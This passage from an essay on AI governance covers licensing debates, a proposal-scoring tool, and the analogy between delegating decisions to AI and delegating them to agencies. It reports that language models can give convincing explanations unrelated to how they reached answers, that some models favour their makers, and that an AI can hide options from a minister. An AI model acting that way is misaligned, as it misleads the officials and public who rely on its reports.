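The events of June also didn't settle whether licensing is a good idea. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, faulted the order a week before the export controls for not being mandatory. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The Center for American Progress accepted that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wanted Congress to require disclosure and let the courts review the decision. These writers disagree about values and about consequences that nobody can yet observe, so a more accurate vote count would not resolve their disagreement.

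Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe an AI tool that scores how strongly a proposal emphasises safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. It doesn't judge whether the proposal is desirable or would work. They argue that no policy analysis can be free of values, because somebody has to choose what to measure and how to weight it, so a tool should show those choices and let users dispute them. Readers can dispute the 0.8 and the 0.2 in the feasibility score only because the researchers published them.

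### Delegating the decision itself

Officials could go further and let AI systems make some governance decisions, such as which models need a safety evaluation before release. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in American administrative law, the rules that govern federal agencies. Congress has long faced a similar problem because it gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may not share its aims.

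He draws lessons from how Congress and the courts manage this. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Agencies must consider public comments and give their true reasons, as in the Department of Transportation's rulemaking. A court that can't judge whether a chemical limit is correct can therefore still check whether the agency looked at the evidence and explained itself.

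Applied to AI, this would let an AI system propose the threshold at which a developer must run a full evaluation. The system would follow clear instructions, and an accountable person might make the final decision. Caputo, who calls his analysis preliminary, suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, might stay with people or with AI systems under close human direction. He argues for delegating the rest because AI systems may become better than people at designing complex rules, and because refusing their help would also have downsides.

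The comparison with agencies is weakest when it comes to the reasons given for a decision. An official who lies about her reasons can be questioned under oath and lose her job. A language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and it can't be meaningfully punished for doing so. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more about its reasons than courts can learn about an official's. Until they do, an AI system's written explanation is much weaker evidence of how it reached its answer than an agency's explanation is of how it made its decision.

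Licensing adds a conflict of interest, because an AI system that decided which models to release would be judging its own maker or its maker's competitors. Finke and Casper found measurable favouritism in models from four of the seven companies they tested.

People don't always meet these standards themselves. The test for which models count under the June order is classified. In October, Conner reported that the administration had still not published the framework, so a developer that is refused can't check the decision against a public rule. If an AI system ran the same process with published criteria and a written reason for each refusal, outsiders could check it more easily in that respect, but they would be less sure that the stated reasons were the real ones.

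An office can also delegate a decision without meaning to. Suppose it asks an AI system for five options and tells it to leave out anything with less than a 10% chance of passing. If the system gives a frontier licence an 8% chance, the minister chooses from the other options without ever seeing that one. The system has then made a political decision that looks like analysis. To prevent this, the office can have the system list every option it dropped, with its estimate and the constraint it judged decisive, on a page the minister reads before choosing.
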